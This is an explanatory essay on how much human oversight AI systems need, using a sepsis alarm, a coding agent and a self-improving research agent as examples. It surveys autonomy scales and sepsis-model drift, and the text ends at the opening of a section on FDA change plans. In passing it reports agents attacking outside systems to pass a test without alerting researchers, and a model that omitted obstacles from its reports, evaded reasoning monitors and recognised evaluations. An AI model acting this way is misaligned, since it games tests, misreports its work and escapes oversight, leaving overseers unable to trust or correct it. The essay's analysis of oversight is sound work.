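# How Much Human Oversight AI Systems Need as They Become More General and Start to Change Themselves

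## What oversight is and why the need for it changes

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is people's ability to observe an AI system, judge what it does, and correct, update or stop it. Laws, company policies and product instructions call for oversight, often without specifying what it should consist of or how much a given system needs. The following three systems show how much that need can vary.

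The simplest case is a hospital alarm that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' vital signs and laboratory results. It computes a risk score for each patient and sounds an alert when the score passes a threshold. A nurse or doctor decides whether the alert is right, and also has to notice patients the alarm misses. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes the clinician's part in a similar early-warning system for intensive care: overriding its priorities, adjusting its thresholds, and taking a case to senior staff or the supplier when the system misses a pattern. Somebody also has to check, over months, that the scores still match what happens to patients, because a new blood test or a different mix of patients can make the scores inaccurate without any visible fault.

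The next example is a coding agent. An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many actions of its own, usually with software tools. When a programmer asks this one to fix a fault, it reads files, edits them, runs tests and tries again. The programmer states the goal, answers the agent's requests for permission, and reviews the changes before they go into the product. Unlike ordinary code review, this oversight also has to cover what the agent does along the way. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that agents may silently edit or delete files or make private data public. Nobody can list every possible sequence of actions beforehand, because agents are meant to be flexible, so the programmer has to judge some actions while the agent works.

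The hardest case is a research agent that edits the code used to train its successor. People choose the research question, grant access and computing power, review the edits, test the resulting model, and decide whether it replaces the old one. The agent's mistakes can persist after it is replaced. Parts of this example are already real. At Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into production systems as of May 2026, according to Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained*, and AI-written code is already used to build later models. By September Claude was "leading" 26% of the company's model research and development. Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) uses "leading" to mean that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. People still make the larger decisions.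 Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

### What people can change, and what a system can change

Each of these systems has at its centre a model, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples or tasks, scores the results, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats. In most products the weights then stay fixed until the developer trains the model further or replaces it. Developers can also update a system without changing the weights, by changing the instructions, memory or tools the model uses.

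OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has described large models as grown more than designed (Kumari, 2026, *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement*). Researchers can study single mechanisms inside a model and still lack a full explanation of the whole. Developers therefore learn what an update did mainly by testing the new model, because they can't work out its effects from the new weights.

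An intervention is a single act of oversight, such as refusing an action, correcting an output or switching the system off. It can be as small as a nurse dismissing an alert. A very large one took place in autumn 2026, when OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, also count retraining and redesign as interventions. They say that to intervene, an overseer must understand enough to recognise when to act and must have the power to act. A ward nurse may see that the sepsis alarm has gone wrong but be unable to change its threshold, and the supplier's engineer who can change it may never see the patients.

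Generality is the range of different tasks a system can do, and autonomy is how much it does without a person directing or approving each step. (Researchers grade autonomy on several scales.) The two often increase together, but not always. A car's fuel injection controller does one task with no human involvement, while a chatbot can discuss almost anything but waits for a person's message before each reply. Generality alone also seems a poor guide to how much oversight a system needs. *Humanwashing* (2026) reports that a white paper's case studies assign a chatbot little need for oversight and contrast it with a healthcare triage system, which does far less but whose recommendations affect patients' treatment.

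Self-modification is when a system changes its own instructions, memory, tools, code or weights. A coding agent that saves a note to skip a slow test next time has slightly modified itself. Strictly speaking, the research agent changes its successor rather than itself. The difference matters less to an overseer than it seems, because in both cases people tested one system and will rely on another.

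### Oversight and real-time control

The most familiar form of oversight is a person watching a system, ready to stop it, but this is impractical for many systems. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) finds that regulations and standards use "oversight" and "control" almost interchangeably, and it separates the two. In its scheme, control acts before or during operation to prevent a failure, through programmed limits, a sealed-off test environment or a person who must approve an action. Oversight detects failures, remedies them, or changes the rules and incentives so that they don't recur. It includes audits, incident reviews, the right to appeal an automated decision, and legal liability.

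Manheim and Homewood also recognise an "active" oversight, in which people monitor a running system and intervene, so timing alone does not distinguish oversight from control. When these people intervene, they are exercising control. Manheim and Homewood argue, and it seems right, that oversight meant to prevent harm always needs some control to act through. An auditor who finds a dangerous pattern in the coding agent's logs prevents no harm until someone narrows the agent's permissions.

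The distinction between control and oversight depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Manheim and Homewood give the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. The inspector oversees the line if the two are treated as separate, but is part of the system's control if they are treated as one. This section's definition of oversight includes the human role in both cases. A limit that software enforces by itself is control without oversight, but people exercise oversight when they periodically decide whether that limit is still right.

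The distinction matters in practice because real-time human control soon becomes unworkable. Fuel injection happens too fast for a person to control. Manheim and Homewood also argue that watching a language model change a complex program in real time is not meaningful oversight, since even the program's developers very often don't understand what a change will affect. Tests can catch some of the damage. For an agent on a long task, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of each action "impossible by construction". The alternatives are monitoring for exceptions, which requires a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones, and later review, which requires a record of what the agent did.

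### Needing people to work, and needing people to be safe

A system may need human involvement in two ways. It may need people to keep it working, by retraining it, handling the cases it can't, and telling it what to do next. It may also need people to keep it safe, by checking it, correcting it and stopping it. The first is called the operating need here, and the second the safety need.

The operating and safety needs for oversight are hard to tell apart with the sepsis alarm, because engineers who retrain it after the patient population shifts both restore its usefulness and prevent missed diagnoses. The two needs are easier to distinguish with the coding agent. Explaining an ambiguous request or rescuing the agent when it gets stuck helps it operate, whereas refusing it permission to delete a database serves the safety need, since the agent would have run well without the refusal. The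 difference is even clearer with the research agent, which may need no help to finish an experiment and still hand over a training change that no one has properly examined.

Baum and Laux draw a similar distinction. A person is a gate if the process can't produce output without them, and a switch if it can run without them but they can redirect or override it. They count only switches as human oversight, and only when the person is prepared and able to reduce risk substantially. By this definition, someone who clicks "approve" on everything without judgment is a gate but not an overseer. Gates don't correspond exactly to the operating need, or switches to the safety need. For example, the coding agent's permission prompt is a gate, but its designers put it there for safety.

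When an agent stops asking for help, its owner has good evidence that the operating need has fallen. But the people who used to help may also have been the only ones looking at what the agent did. An owner who confuses the different needs for oversight may wrongly conclude that these people are now surplus.

### Three claims and a rival

How the needs change as systems develop is an empirical matter, and it comes down to three claims:

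1. The operating need falls as generality rises.
2. The safety need rises with autonomy, with reach (the systems, data and people that a system's actions can affect) and with self-modification.
3. People's capacity to meet the safety need falls as the work becomes faster, larger in volume and harder to judge.

Everyday experience supports the claim about the operating need. A general agent can work out the steps from a loosely worded request, while a narrow tool needs an engineer for each new use. But a general system that does many tasks badly may need more human help than a narrow one that does its single task well. Even the most advanced systems still need people to operate them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and reported in November 2026 that people remain in control of it and that much of the speed-up comes from using models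 as research assistants. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* also quotes METR on "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised one of METR's conclusions, that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

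According to an undated National Law Review article, safety requires little more than ordinary supervision for a model that drafts emails, but close, documented supervision for a model with permission to modify its own code, including human approval before it changes itself or builds a successor. The article's evidence is an incident in which agents from a group of more than 1,200 in a developer's test environment coordinated through a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems to pass a test. None of them alerted a researcher, and the developer noticed nothing until one of the targets began tracking the attack. The incident illustrates the risks of giving agents autonomy and access to outside systems, but the argument about self-modification so far rests mostly on how harm could happen. Sarma and colleagues note that research agents have insider-level access to a laboratory's code,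 data and models, so someone who compromised one could subtly influence later systems.

*Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, reasonably objects to treating all AI self-improvement alike. It distinguishes "weak" from "strong" recursion and points out that using AI to improve AI is a longstanding practice in the field. It argues that the danger lies in the much narrower case of letting AI control the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. If so, the need for oversight should depend more on who makes the decisions than on who writes the code. It will also depend on corrigibility, a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown.

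The claim about capacity has the most direct support, though much of it comes from software work. Business Standard reports that Anthropic's engineers merge about eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and there is no evidence that they read code eight times as fast. Mitchell and colleagues write that people who face a stream of permission requests stop attending to what they approve. They add that experienced developers take an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. They also cite an "irony of automation" that Lisanne Bainbridge identified in 1983: the more an automated system does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared the operator is to step in when it fails.

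A model's own behavior may also make its work harder to judge. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is the company's first public model to reach the "High" level on its scale for AI self-improvement. According to the system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. The capacity for oversight can also grow. Before widening internal use of the model, OpenAI improved the isolation of its research environments and built Control Room, a central system that watches the models' tasks and can halt them, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). Such tools may not keep up, especially in an intelligence explosion, an AI-driven acceleration that would squeeze years of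 AI progress into months or less.

A reasonable counterargument is that a more reliable system needs less checking. As errors get rarer, each hour of review finds fewer of them. Review can also introduce errors. Gaube and colleagues note that human overseers can add inaccuracies and biases, so a person who overrides a very good sepsis alarm may do more harm than good. Developers also report that their systems are improving in relevant ways. In its own tests, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra responded more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests, without a rise in needless refusals. Some uses, such as Manheim and Homewood's example of a text adventure game, hardly need supervision to begin with.

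A little arithmetic shows where the two sides disagree. Suppose a system takes *n* consequential actions, a fraction *p* of them go wrong, each failure does harm *h* on average, and people catch and repair a fraction *c* of the failures in time. The expected harm is then

*n* × *p* × *h* × (1 − *c*).

Manheim and Homewood suggest a rough measure that can stand in for *c*. It multiplies the share of actions that reviewers cover by the share of failures they detect in those actions and the share of detected failures they remedy. In an invented example, the coding agent performs 1,000 actions with an error rate of 1 in 100. Reviewers cover 90% of the actions, detect half of the failures in them and remedy 80% of those they detect, so *c* is 36% and about 6 of the 10 failures go unremedied. The agent's replacement is ten times as reliable but performs 50,000 actions, of which the same reviewers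 can cover only 10%. If they detect and remedy failures at the same rates, *c* falls to 4% and 48 of the 50 failures go unremedied.

The rival claim would have held if volume had risen less. It concerns *p*, while the claims about safety and capacity concern *n*, *h* and *c*, so both sides can be right about their own terms, and the answer will differ between systems. The formula also assumes that failures are accidental. A misaligned system, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might fail mostly where nobody is looking, and the error rate its developer measured in tests would then be too low. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being evaluated.

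A new version of the sepsis alarm barely changes the number of patients or the harm from a missed case, so a lower error rate may well justify fewer checks. A single update to the research agent, however, can change all four quantities at once. Outsiders would struggle to estimate them because little information is available. Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting by the leading developers even on how much of their research they have automated.

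## Grading a system before choosing its oversight

An assessor rarely knows in advance how often a system will fail or how much harm each failure will do. But before the system runs, the assessor can see what range of tasks it can do, which decisions it makes without a person, what irreversible damage it could cause, and which parts of itself it can alter. Researchers have built several scales for grading such features. The scales measure different things, so "level 3" on one can mean something different from "level 3" on another.

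### Scales of automation

The oldest scale still in common use comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which studied undersea vehicles and mechanical arms that a person operates from a distance. It set out ten ways to divide the work between the operator and a computer. In the condensed version that later papers usually print, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. At levels 7 to 9 it acts first, then informs the person always (7), if asked (8), or if it decides to (9). At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

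The step from level 5 to level 6 probably matters most for oversight, because a distracted operator who doesn't respond blocks the action at level 5 but allows it at level 6. A system that asks for permission but proceeds when the prompt times out is at level 6, even if the vendor describes this as human approval.

A single number for a whole system doesn't show which parts of its task are automated, and Sheridan later helped to revise the scheme. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and gave each stage its own level. The sepsis alarm would get a high level for the first two stages because it collects measurements and computes the risk without help. It would get a low level for choosing an action and the lowest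 for carrying one out, since clinicians decide on the treatment and give it. Parasuraman and colleagues judged a design first by its effects on people's workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and loss of skill, and second by its reliability and the consequences of bad decisions. They put the effects on people first because they reasoned that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it.

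The 1978 scale is still a reference point. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) defines five levels for AI in software development and matches each to a range on that scale.

### Capability, autonomy and the user's role

Scales of automation suit a machine with a known job. For AI that can take on many jobs, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) grades capability and autonomy separately. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across most mental tasks.) The capability grade combines breadth, either narrow or general, with performance. Performance levels range from about the ability of an unskilled person, through the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, to better than every human. Under this scheme, AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of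 proteins, is narrow and superhuman, while the chatbots of 2023 were general and at the lowest performance level.

Their autonomy scale has six levels, in which AI is absent, a tool, a consultant, a collaborator, an expert or an agent. Greater capability "unlocks" the higher levels without forcing anyone to use them. They point out that even when fully self-driving cars are widely available, people may have reasons to drive by hand, such as weather that makes the sensors unreliable. The top level is less helpful to an assessor because it implicitly describes an AI that acts as people intend without continuous oversight and knows when to consult them. The assessor is trying to find out whether a system does that.

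Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, go further and treat autonomy as a design decision. They imagine one agent, with a fixed model and fixed tools, that receives the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. Its developers could give the user any of five roles:

1. As an operator, the user plans and does the research, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a page.
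2. As a collaborator, the user shares a plan with the agent and can take over any part of its work.
3. As a consultant, the user gives feedback and direction, and can pause the agent but not take over.
4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants permission for a consequential action.
5. As an observer, the user can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

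Companies can already apply this scale to agents they build themselves by using *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts it and calls for stricter controls at higher levels. But the labels are easy to confuse. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such scales, lists one on which the AI is the consultant at level 2 and another on which the user is the consultant at level 3, so a grade is close to useless without the name of its scale.

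Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure an agent's level. Testers run the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at level 5. If it fails, a standby user first gives approvals, then advice, then collaborates more closely until the agent succeeds. The least involvement that was enough sets the level. This is a sensible way to measure how much help the agent needs to complete its tasks, but it provides little information about how much oversight it needs to be safe.

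A more general AI system can be less autonomous than a narrower one. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) grades systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity and generality. A Waymo driverless car gets 4 for autonomy and 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, a chatbot that could only converse, gets 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. The car gets 4 for efficacy and the chatbot gets 2, and these grades are a better guide than generality to which of the two needs closer oversight.

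Complex goals make a system's work harder to check. Reviewers can compare a document summary with one that a person wrote, but they have no such benchmark for a long plan that trades several aims against each other.

The efficacy grade doesn't cover some software agents well. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel sort environments into simulated, physical and "mediated", where the system affects the world only through people. A coding agent that deletes a live database fits none of these well, because the database is real, the agent acts on it directly, and there may be no backup. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel placed Claude 3.5 Sonnet with software tools mainly in the mediated group, while noting that it could also act more directly. They call the scheme initial guidance and suggest that reversibility could be added. For software agents, reversibility probably deserves its own grade.

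These scales also have no separate grade for a system's ability to change itself. *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) counts a system as "self-improving" only if its capability per unit of resource trends upward for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain, and an auditor can inspect the changes. This test measures whether a system succeeds at improving itself, but an overseer first needs to know what the system can change. An agent that rewrote its own instructions and got worse would fail the test, but someone would still need to review the rewrite.

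### Tools and agents

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four kinds of system. An oracle answers questions, so people can check each answer before acting on it. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one, so people can check it between commands. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to pursue broad, long-range goals, with no natural point for a check. A tool is ordinary software with no goals of its own. Developers could limit autonomy by building only tools, but Bostrom doubted that calling something a tool makes it safe, because software that searches powerfully enough for a solution may find one that its programmers never intended and would not want.

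K. Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) makes the most developed case for staying close to tools. It argues that AI development is heading towards many services, each with a bounded task, which together could do whatever a single general agent could. One service would be developing new services, so even rapid self-improvement would not require an agent that rewrites itself. This is attractive for oversight because a bounded service has known inputs and a known job, so people can test how well it does that job, much as a hospital tests the sepsis alarm.

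The essayist Gwern Branwen had already made the main counterargument in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), a response to earlier proposals of the same kind. He argued that agents win commercially because a tool has to wait for a slow human to act on its output. He also argued that agents become more capable, because a system that can choose actions can also choose which data to learn from, which calculations to run and which other programs to use.

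The market has mostly developed as Gwern expected. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) report in *Regulating AI Agents* that people now widely use agents to write software, run business activities and handle personal tasks. Feng and colleagues give a reason why bounded services can't simply be combined into a larger system. If every agent in a system were level 1, they would all be waiting for somebody to assign them work. Either a person has to assign it, which slows everything down, or another piece of software does, and that software then looks a lot like an agent.

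Commercial pressure to build more general and autonomous systems doesn't make them necessary. AlphaFold outperformed human experts without a general agent around it. Autonomy also doesn't reliably improve results. In an experiment that Gardhouse and colleagues describe, Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine in 2025, and it lost money, partly by selling metal cubes below cost. A later version, with improved models and a second agent as its "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's offices but then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*, where it gave away a games console. Those models are now old, so the result is better evidence about the setting than about what agents can do today. The same system did well in one office and badly in another, which is a reason to grade the deployment as well as the model.

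Drexler seems right that much useful work can stay in bounded services, and Gwern seems right that someone will usually want to connect them. For an assessor, what happens to a system's output matters more than whether the system is called a tool or an agent. Feng and colleagues conclude that an agent that earns money by itself carries similar risks to one that needs a user's simple approval to do so. If a person approves every suggestion without reviewing it, or a script feeds the suggestions straight into another program, the tool should be graded as an agent.

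### What a single level leaves out

Two criticisms apply to nearly all of these scales. The first is that a single level averages over very different tasks. A coding agent may run tests unasked, wait for permission to install software and have no access to customer data. Calling that agent "level 4" describes only part of it. Grading the parts separately fixes this problem fairly well. Parasuraman and colleagues graded by stage, and Morris and colleagues likewise allow one system to have different levels of autonomy in different circumstances.

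The other criticism is that a level describes how work is divided, but not whether the overseer understands what is going on. Manheim and Homewood trace this omission to a common reading of a decision model by the military strategist John Boyd, in which people observe, orient themselves, decide and act. Levels of autonomy describe who decides and who acts, but the failures that critics report, such as operators losing track of the situation, happen mostly at the orienting stage. For example, two programmers can both be approvers at level 4 even if one wrote the code the agent is changing and the other joined the company yesterday.

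One proposed remedy is to avoid the extremes of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels, in which the person and computer share the work, as a way to keep operators involved and aware. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with the human-factors researcher David Kaber, are wary of relying on predictions like this. They agree with him that existing models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want research to move from artificial tasks to real operating environments. Another remedy is variable autonomy, where the person's role changes with the situation. Manheim and Homewood think this could help where the person can understand and judge quickly enough.

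The assessment needs a separate entry for the overseer's understanding of the system, because the scales grade only the system itself, and a finer scale would still do so. According to Manheim and Homewood, the overseer generally needs to know the system's inputs and outputs, how its parts interact, and how it responds to different kinds of change. Overseers often also need an instrument, as a driver needs a speedometer.

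### Grading the three examples

The table below shows grades for the sepsis alarm, the coding agent and the research agent. The generality grades use Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, the autonomy grades use Feng and colleagues' user roles, and the other two grades are in words. Each grade is a judgement about one imagined deployment, and another hospital or company could reasonably disagree.

| | Sepsis alarm | Coding agent | Research agent |
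|---|---|---|---|
| **Generality** | 1: a single task | 2: a family of related software tasks | 3: coding, experiment design, analysis and writing |
| **Autonomy** | Level 1: the clinician is the operator | Level 4: the programmer is an approver | Level 4 between experiments, near level 5 within one |
| **Reversibility** | Staff can dismiss a false alert; harm from a missed case may be permanent | Programmers can undo file edits; they may be unable to undo a deletion or a leak | Researchers can undo code edits; they may be unable to undo the effects of a successor already in use |
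| **Power to change itself** | None: engineers make every update | Small: saved notes and some settings | Large: the code that trains its successor |
| **Suitable oversight** | A clinician's decision on each alert; sampled review of patients who triggered none | Approval of irreversible actions; monitoring with power to intervene during the run; sampled review of minor edits | Approval of each change to the successor's training; monitoring in an isolated environment; no deployment of a successor that reviewers can't assess |

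When a person has to step in depends mostly on how easily a mistake can be undone. If it is easy to undo, reviewing a sample of the system's actions afterwards is enough. If the damage grows until someone notices, people need to monitor the system while it runs and be able to intervene. If nobody can undo the action, a person has to approve it first. Approval only works when the approver can judge the action. If no one can, the options are to withhold the system's permission to take it or not to deploy the system. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are contained, its capabilities are limited and its alignment is robust. Feng and colleagues think there may be a case for full autonomy in a closed environment, or where human involvement demonstrably makes the results worse.

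The autonomy grade shows how much human effort a given form of oversight would take. Approval adds little work for the alarm, because a clinician is treating the patient anyway. If the hospital connected the alarm to a drug pump, the clinician's check would disappear and the alarm would need a new grade, even if its software stayed the same. If a programmer had to approve every action the coding agent took, they would soon be clicking without paying attention, as Mitchell and colleagues describe, so it makes sense to require approval only for a short list of actions. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential, so it is safer for the programmer to write the list and for the software to block those actions until somebody approves them.

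The more general a system is, the less a sample of its work shows about how it will handle other tasks. Results for last month's patients are a fair guide to results for next month's, unless the mix of patients changes. But a reviewer who has checked fifty of the coding agent's web-page fixes has learned little about how it would handle a payment system. Reviewers should therefore sample each type of task separately, and watch more closely when the agent starts on a new type.

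A system's ability to change itself affects how long its grade stays valid. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body issue certificates stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. A change to the agent's model, prompts, tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer then has to renew it, perhaps by a faster route if the change is minor. The sepsis alarm could keep its certificate until its supplier's next update. The coding agent could put its own certificate in doubt by saving a note that changes how it works later, so reviewers should read its notes as well as its code. The research agent's job is to build a successor that nobody has graded yet, and that successor should be graded before it inherits any of the old agent's permissions.

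## Overseeing narrow tools and approving their updates

Of the three example systems, the sepsis alarm is the easiest to oversee, because it does one job and engineers make every change to it. Developers and hospitals can follow a simple procedure for tools of this kind:

1. Fix the purpose. The developer writes down which patients the alarm covers, what counts as sepsis, how early a warning has to come and what staff will do with it.
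2. Test the model on held-out cases, meaning patients whose records played no part in its training.
3. Deploy it, with an alert threshold that balances missed cases against false alarms.
4. Watch for drift, the loss of performance that sets in as the world departs from the training data.
5. Retrain the model on newer data if it has drifted too far.
6. Retest the new version before it replaces the old one.

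The later steps are useful only if the first is done well. A model can do well on held-out cases and still be of little use on the ward if the test uses the wrong measure of success. This happened with a sepsis model widely used in American hospitals.

### A sepsis model that passed the wrong test

Epic Systems, a company that sells hospital record software, released its sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays. The main measure was the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than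 a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect model scores 1. Epic had reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63.

At the study's alert threshold, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67%) while raising alerts in 18% of all stays. Only about one in eight stays with an alert involved sepsis. The model caught only 183 patients whom staff had not already given timely antibiotics, the group a warning could have helped most.

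The cause was a mistake in step 1, not drift. University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that Epic had identified sepsis from billing records and dated its onset to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Epic therefore counted it as a successful prediction when the model flagged sepsis that staff had already noticed. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, given its definition. Held-out testing could not expose the labeling mistake because the held-out cases had the same labels. The weak performance wasn't limited to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies with a combined cohort of 922,754 and found an AUROC of 0.65, with very large differences between sites.

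Epic released a revised model in 2022. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) ran both versions on 227,091 patient encounters at four health systems. The new version's accuracy scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 and the old one's from 0.65 to 0.84, so the update was an improvement. But the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 at one site and 37 at another, so a hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could catch a very different share of cases. Staff would also have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who develops sepsis in the next 12 hours. The accuracy scores exclude patients who became septic in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up as many as 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

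All four sites tuned the new model on data from their own past patients before using it, so the results may not hold for a hospital that skips this step. By Epic's own count, more than 100 organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, so they were not getting any benefit from the new one.

### How performance decays

In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues report what is probably the largest experiment on drift. They paired each of 32 datasets, on weather, flight delays, share prices and waiting times at outpatient clinics, with four standard kinds of model, which gave 128 combinations. For each combination they simulated 20,000 deployments. In each one, they trained the model on one year of data up to a random date, tested it on data from some days or months later, and divided the later error by the error at the time of training.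 Performance degraded in 91% of the combinations, even though they had chosen datasets without abrupt jumps and models that predicted well at the start.

That figure is easy to misuse because, as *High Time for Pathology AI* points out, it does not estimate how many medical tools will degrade, and it combines slow losses with sudden collapses. How performance fell matters more to someone monitoring a model. Some models worked well for a year and then failed abruptly. On one dataset, a neural network did this while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate. Monitoring incoming data for changes is therefore not enough, because one model can fail on data that another handles well.

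In medicine the measured losses are often smaller. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive-care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. Per 100 admissions, about 11 of them with sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had with the 2008–2010 patients. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* followed a model that predicts which children will need a hospital bed. Without retraining, its AUROC fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024, while weekly retraining kept it at 0.838.

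The children's model lost more in calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match what happens. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. The model's calibration error roughly quadrupled over the same years. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found a similar pattern in four clinical systems in routine use, where calibration often worsened before any detectable change in how well the system ranked patients. A hospital that tracks only the AUROC, which measures ranking, may therefore notice the problem late. Poor calibration also changes which patients trigger an alarm, because the alarm fires when a score passes a fixed threshold.

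Either measure can be checked only once the records show which patients had sepsis, which can take weeks. Kopanitsa found that missing inputs and slow data feeds gave earlier warning. The number of alerts can also give early warning. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. Within three weeks of that case, the share of patients who set off Epic's alarm each day rose from 9% to 21%, and total alerts rose by 43% even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

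Nobody knows whether those alerts were wrong, because the study didn't measure their accuracy and the patients who remained after hospitals cancelled routine surgery were sicker on average. Pausing the alarm still seems defensible, because staff had designed their response to it for bacterial sepsis and were facing a virus. But the pause came three to four weeks after Michigan's first COVID-19 admission. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends setting warning and stop thresholds in advance, keeping a way to return to the previous version, and finding the cause of a shift before retraining. For example, if a laboratory has started to report a blood test in different units, engineers should repair the data feed rather than retrain the model.

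### Locking a model or letting it learn

A locked model's weights stay fixed between releases, while an adaptive model keeps adjusting its weights using data it encounters in use. Locking ensures that hospitals use the same model that was tested, but that model becomes outdated over time. An adaptive model may keep up with changing conditions, but *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* notes that it could diverge from the version the regulator reviewed.

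An adaptive model can also learn from the effects of its own alerts. Suppose the sepsis alarm goes off for a patient who has no infection, and a cautious doctor orders a blood culture and antibiotics. The hospital's records now show a suspected infection, and if the model is retrained on those records, the false alert will count as correct. Wong and colleagues raised a related worry about their 2026 results, since their definition of sepsis depended partly on such orders. They found no change in sepsis rates after the new model was introduced, which is somewhat reassuring, but their model was not retraining itself on records it had helped create.

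Automatic retraining can also make a model lose old abilities as it learns new ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Vela and colleagues write that routine retraining would need a reliable signal that it is due, a robust way to do it, and constant access to recent correct answers. They report that many high-risk industries, including healthcare, have preferred to avoid automated retraining.

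For the sepsis alarm, the best choice is usually a series of locked versions, each tested before release. The children's admission study suggests that this need not reduce performance much, because monthly retraining did about as well as weekly, and a month leaves some time for a test. Locking should cover more than the model's weights, since lowering the alert threshold from 37 to 14 changes the alarm a great deal without changing the model. *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine* advises developers to record the data and software behind each release, and to reassess performance whenever they retrain the model, move a threshold or change how inputs reach it.

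### The FDA's predetermined change control plan

Frequent updates fit badly with a system in which a regulator approves one fixed product. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, therefore lets manufacturers submit planned changes for review along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application each time. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August of that year, after a first final version in December 2024. The guidance recommends a plan in three parts.

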